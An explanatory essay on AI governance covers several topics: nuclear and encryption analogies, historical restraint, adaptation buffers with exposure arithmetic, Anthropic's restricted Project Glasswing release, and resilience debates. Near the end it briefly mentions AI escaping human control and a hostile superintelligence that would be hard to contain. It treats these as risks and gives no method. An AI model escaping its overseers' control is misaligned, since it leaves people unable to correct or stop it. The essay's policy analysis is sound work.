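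*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and defends the comparison against critics who list such differences. Hatz argues that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. She discusses the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in her review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. Chinese leaders might see a freeze on AI training in much the same way if it came while American companies were ahead, even if inspectors could easily count the chips.

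### Published weights and encryption

Anyone can copy published weights, and many people want to use them. The same two features defeated the encryption controls. Vermeer warns policymakers against any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

The comparison with encryption is weaker for models that don't exist yet. A competent programmer could write encryption software from published papers, so blocking American products still left hundreds of foreign ones available. But nobody can work out a frontier model's weights from a paper. The weights have to come from one of a few developers with enough chips, or be stolen, so a government has a chance to act before they are published, which it never had with PGP.

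Size also makes some difference. PGP's source code fitted in a book. The weights of GLM-5.2, compressed to 372 gigabytes, would fill about 500,000 volumes of 500 pages, at 3,000 characters per page and four bits per character. Printing the weights, as the publisher did with PGP's code, would not work, but a disk that holds the whole file fits in a pocket. Running the model is a bigger obstacle, because it takes expensive chips, whereas any home computer could run PGP.

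The harms also differ. Encryption mainly prevented police and spies from reading messages, and its spread protected everyone who banked or shopped online. Vermeer thinks the security risks of encryption were probably smaller than the risks people now discuss for AI. If he is right, failing to control weights could do much more harm, but a control that works only partly could also do much more good. The licensing rules worked on large sellers for years, and courts could close a shop that sold DVD-copying software. Rules for the companies that host open-weight models might work the same way.

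### How the record misleads

The table depends on which cases historians noticed. A weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in an archive, so it is easier to miss than one that armies used. In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often societies hold back, and that they tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He cites Edward Teller's unbuilt design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and notes that governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Elsewhere he says he has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation.

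Some of Maas's examples are weaker than they first appear. He lists Project West Ford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit and bounce radio signals off them. The needles went up in 1963 and the system worked for a while, but communications satellites did the job better and replaced it, as the gun replaced the bow. The Tokugawa "ban" is another weak example. Maas accepts that motives are often hard to establish, and that cost or a belief that the technology wouldn't work explains some cases. In others, he finds that concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure affected the decision.

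A hypothetical example shows how far these errors can shift the result. Suppose there have been 100 tempting technologies, and societies built 70 and held back from 30, so the true rate of restraint is 30 per cent. If historians remember nine-tenths of the first group but only a fifth of the second, the record contains 63 built and 6 restrained, and restraint appears to succeed about 9 per cent of the time. If a researcher instead finds every case but mistakes 30 useless inventions for restrained ones, the rate appears to be 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent.

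Secrecy can also make restraint look more successful than it was, as it did with Soviet biological weapons until 1989. And no one knows how long the controls still in place will last. In 1850, Japan's restraint had succeeded for more than two centuries, but it ended soon afterward.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* excludes useless inventions by counting only cases in which somebody gave up a substantial gain because of harms to others. This test is much stricter than Maas's and would exclude West Ford. But the sample still depends on who picks the cases. People who want a pause tend to cite cloning and CFCs, while people who think a pause is hopeless cite encryption. Vermeer says he selected his four technologies mainly because influential people were already citing them in debates about AI, so his sample reflects those debates as well as the history.

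### The favourable conditions that AI lacks

In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas lists conditions that seem to have helped individual countries or organisations give up a technology: slow development, uncertain rewards, nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution and public dislike of the idea. He considers these conditions absent or weaker for AI, which he says also lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible.

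He wrote that in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, and the first condition has become less favourable since. Each new model can earn money as soon as it goes on sale, which helps to pay for the next. A nuclear-powered aircraft, one of the abandoned projects on his list, could earn nothing until it flew, so its sponsors could cancel it without taking a product away from anyone. Control of AI is also divided among several companies and at least two governments, although the supply of chips is far more concentrated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which proposes building the means to stop AI development worldwide, acknowledges that comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful before its development has to stop.

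Public opinion could change faster than either of the others. Vermeer notes that developers promptly ignored a 2023 call to pause AI experiments, even though many of them had signed it, but thinks the outcome might be different after an incident that made the danger obvious. Maas suggests that governments could act without waiting for one, by changing how officials perceive AI, altering the interests of the institutions involved, or redirecting hardware investment towards less dangerous kinds of AI. His precedent for redirecting hardware is early neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, which may have lost decades because the available machines and money favoured a rival approach.

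## What a delay is worth

Because training keeps getting cheaper, a given level of AI ability will probably reach anyone who wants it eventually. A developer or government may still delay this, and the value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra time.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and strengthening safeguards. She accepts that AI may soon make massive attacks easier and that somebody would attempt them. But she objects that such a policy has to block a fixed level of ability, such as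 helping a beginner make smallpox, and that level gets cheaper to reach every year.

Toner asks readers to imagine that atomic bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on the most advanced AI models stay effective for longer, because those models keep needing enormous clusters of chips. Toner therefore thinks export controls could limit who builds the largest models but can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

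During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner, who is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, suggests they could use the time to retrain power grid operators, build the latest models' abilities into security software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile masks. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying a capability's spread or by recognising earlier that it is coming.

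Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. They look for ways to intervene after a capability has spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by filtering suspicious emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping false documents on its servers, so the thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

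People do some of this without being told to, as pedestrians did when they learned to be careful around cars. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that speed limits and safety campaigns also helped reduce road deaths. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) later proposed a way to measure how well a society could cope with such shocks.

### How long society is exposed

A simple measure shows what a delay can achieve. Suppose defences take D months to deploy, defenders start as soon as the capability appears at the frontier, and the lag before anyone can download it is L months. Society is then exposed for

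D − L months

or not at all if L is longer than D. If defences take 12 months, a lag of four months leaves society exposed for eight, and a lag of ten leaves it exposed for two. These numbers are only illustrative, although four months is close to the shortest lag that researchers have measured for open-weight models in 2026.

Organisations rarely all install defences at the same time. If they install them at a steady rate over the 12 months, some are already protected when the capability spreads. The last column of the table expresses the remaining exposure as the equivalent number of months with nobody protected.

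| Lag (L) | Months exposed (D − L) | Share unprotected when the capability spreads | Equivalent months with nobody protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100% | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 17% | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In this version, the early months of delay are worth the most because the fewest organisations have protected themselves at that point. A four-month delay removes more than half of the exposure.

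By this measure, a delay is wasted if defenders do nothing until attackers have the capability. Society is then exposed for the full 12 months, whether the lag was four months or four years. If a good forecast lets defenders start three months before the capability appears at the frontier, a four-month lag leaves five months of exposure. A month gained by either of Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer therefore reduces exposure by the same amount, provided somebody acts on the forecast.

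### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, saying the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) accepted that reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

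Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic also promised $100 million in credits for running the model. The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* quotes Logan Graham, Anthropic's head of testing for dangerous abilities, as saying defenders should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

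After about six weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Companies that owned the faulty code could fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

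Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and alter and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and outside security firms checked some of the results. Anthropic then reported the flaws privately to the maintainers, normally giving them 90 days before it published details. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

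| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The 12 per cent figure is a little unfair to the maintainers, because many of the reports were recent, so the older reports are a better test. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39 per cent of that group more than five months later. That may understate their progress, because some of the reports were probably mistaken (Anthropic sent many of them unchecked at the maintainers' request) and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Even so, defences for this kind of software clearly take longer to deploy than the time available so far.

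The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, using a separate register that Anthropic publishes. That register gained just 15 fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's main count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Anthropic updates the register rarely and in bulk, which may explain part of the gap, but it has not reconciled the two counts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check.

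Finding security flaws has become so easy that checking and fixing them now limits progress. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moved much of the work onto them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used in a vast number of devices, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic months earlier to slow down.

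It is hard to say whether the restricted release prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 published flaws, and knows of only two that attackers have used. Patrick Garrity, who did the analysis, takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He also told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of flaws attackers use was not growing, although the number reported was. But the figures would look the same if the programme had worked and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them.

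Anthropic's customers soon got something similar. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop strong enough safeguards for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it considered sufficient. For misuse, the delay that matters lasts until people can get such abilities without safeguards, and in July government testers still found the open-weight Kimi K3 well short of the best closed models at hacking. Defenders therefore had at least three months. Large software companies evidently used that time, but many volunteers could not keep up.

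### Patches and pathogens

A software company can write one fix and send it to every customer. Even after an attack, the company can usually stop the same one from working again. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and it also reveals the flaw to attackers, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. The time owners take to install updates is therefore part of D, and a hospital that cannot switch off its scanners for maintenance may take far longer than a person with a laptop.

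Nobody can send out a fix for a virus that is already spreading between people. The first Covid vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was extraordinarily fast, and many poor countries waited much longer for doses. Most of the useful defences have to exist beforehand, including DNA screening, disease monitoring, stocks of masks and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Building these takes years, so a delay of a few months leaves time for only a small part of the work.

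Delay may still be worth as much or more in biology, because each month of exposure may be much more dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, hacking causes 1 unit of harm in each exposed month, while biology carries a 0.1 per cent chance each month of a pandemic that does 10,000 units of harm, which averages 10 units a month.

| | Hacking | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy defences (D) | 12 months | 60 months |
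| Expected harm with a 4-month lag | 8 | 560 |
| Expected harm with a 10-month lag | 2 | 500 |
| Harm avoided by the longer lag | 6 | 60 |

The longer lag prevents three-quarters of the harm from hacking and only about a tenth of the harm from pandemics, but the total harm it prevents is ten times greater for pandemics. A government that looked only at the share of harm it could prevent would wrongly prioritize hacking.

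Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, in which AI gave beginners little clear help, suggests she may have dated its start too early. If so, defenders have gained some time. The preparations she wanted would also help against natural epidemics.

### If no defence works

The measure assumes that D is finite. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers whether some technology may have no adequate defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which both help and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

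Bostrom's main example is an imaginary world in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Physicists in 1930 could not have ruled this out. Cities could not survive for long in such a world, because among billions of people a few would want to destroy one. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals and states from using them. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that this is true.

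If an advanced AI model were a black ball, a longer lag would postpone the disaster but not prevent it, because society would remain exposed for as long as the model existed. Bostrom considers restricting the technology, changing people's motives, policing well enough to stop nearly every attempt, and strengthening global government. For such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while computers look for suspicious behaviour and alert officials. He recognises that a government could use the same system to make a tyranny permanent.

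The most obvious objection is that the system would probably be abused, but it would also make errors. Suppose 80 of the world's 8 billion people are planning an attack, and the system detects each of them with 99 per cent reliability while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people. If the misses were independent, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one plotter got through. The officials who ran the system would also have access to dangerous technology, so somebody would have to watch them. And since nobody can recognise a black ball in advance, governments would have to build the system before they knew whether they needed it.

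Those who think the hypothesis is plausible reply that these harms are still smaller than the end of civilisation. That may be true if the world really is vulnerable, but a government that merely suspects it would be giving up freedom for certain to avoid a disaster that might never happen. Toner, who does not want such surveillance, warns other people worried about AI that calls for indefinite control of dangerous models sound like calls for it. She thinks those who only want a delay of a year or two should say so plainly.

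### Resilience and the pace of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should put resilience ahead of restraint. They define resilience broadly, as preparing to limit both the chance and the severity of harm from unexpected events, such as the leak of a powerful model. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions kept control.

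They argue that restraint fails suddenly. If safety depends on keeping a capability in a few hands, one leak or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy, and by then society will have neglected its other defences. They prefer protections close to the point of attack. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and checks on dangerous biological materials likewise work whether or not the attacker used AI. They also expect AI to help defenders in many fields. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although they have been free to everyone, they came to be used mainly for defence.

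Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that AI will change the economy slowly, because businesses have to redesign their work before they benefit from AI. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to gain much from electricity, since owners had to rearrange whole buildings. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

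More recent figures support Narayanan and Kapoor better on companies than on individuals. A US Census Bureau survey found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 per cent two years later. The bureau then began asking about AI in any part of the business, and at the start of 2026, three years after ChatGPT came out, the share was about 18 per cent. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, a number few products have reached so quickly. Neither figure measures how heavily people use AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think matters most, so their forecast of decades remains open.

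Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that an attacker can do harm without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. They rely instead on defenders' advantages. But defenders usually work in organisations. If a hospital takes years to adopt AI for its paperwork, it will probably take years to adopt it for security too, so the slow adoption that protects jobs also makes D longer.

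The sequel admits that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk and calls Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". It also explains why governments might waste a delay. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government finds difficult, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. Anyone who doubts that governments will improve in time has a reason to prefer the order, even if it is worse policy in principle.

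The practical disagreement with Toner is smaller than the titles suggest. She supports short delays but opposes permanent ones. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run and that tests before release could give defenders time, but they fear that each restriction will lead to a stronger one as models spread. Their advice depends on AI remaining controllable. They concede that open models and wide access, which they recommend for resilience, would make a hostile superintelligence harder to contain. Toner also doubts that adaptation would help much against AI that escapes human control, since people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

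### What holding back costs

Every month of delay also postpones a capability's benefits. If defences take 12 months, lengthening the lag from four months to ten removes six months of benefits and six months of exposure. Lengthening it from ten months to 16 removes another six months of benefits but only two of exposure. Once the defences are ready, further delay removes only benefits, unless the defences are unreliable.

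The loss depends on how narrowly a developer can aim the restriction. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing a model's knowledge of virology, which might hinder a terrorist but would also hinder students and scientists trying to cure diseases. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview was broader, because the general-purpose model could also have helped people with work unrelated to security.

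Defenders lose access too. Hosted models would not help Hugging Face's staff investigate the July break-in. Project Glasswing was meant to avoid this by giving defenders the model first, but it reached few of them. Its expansion in June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, bringing the total to around 200. Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

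Somebody has to choose who gets access, and that gives them power over everybody else. In this case a private company decided which banks and software makers could inspect their code with its best model, and several of the first partners were among the richest companies in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor add that restraint leaves only researchers at a few companies with the deep access needed to study safety. Anthropic had a defensible rule for choosing the organisations it added in June. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A small town's water company would hardly meet that standard, and it is also less likely than a bank to have staff who can fix the flaws.
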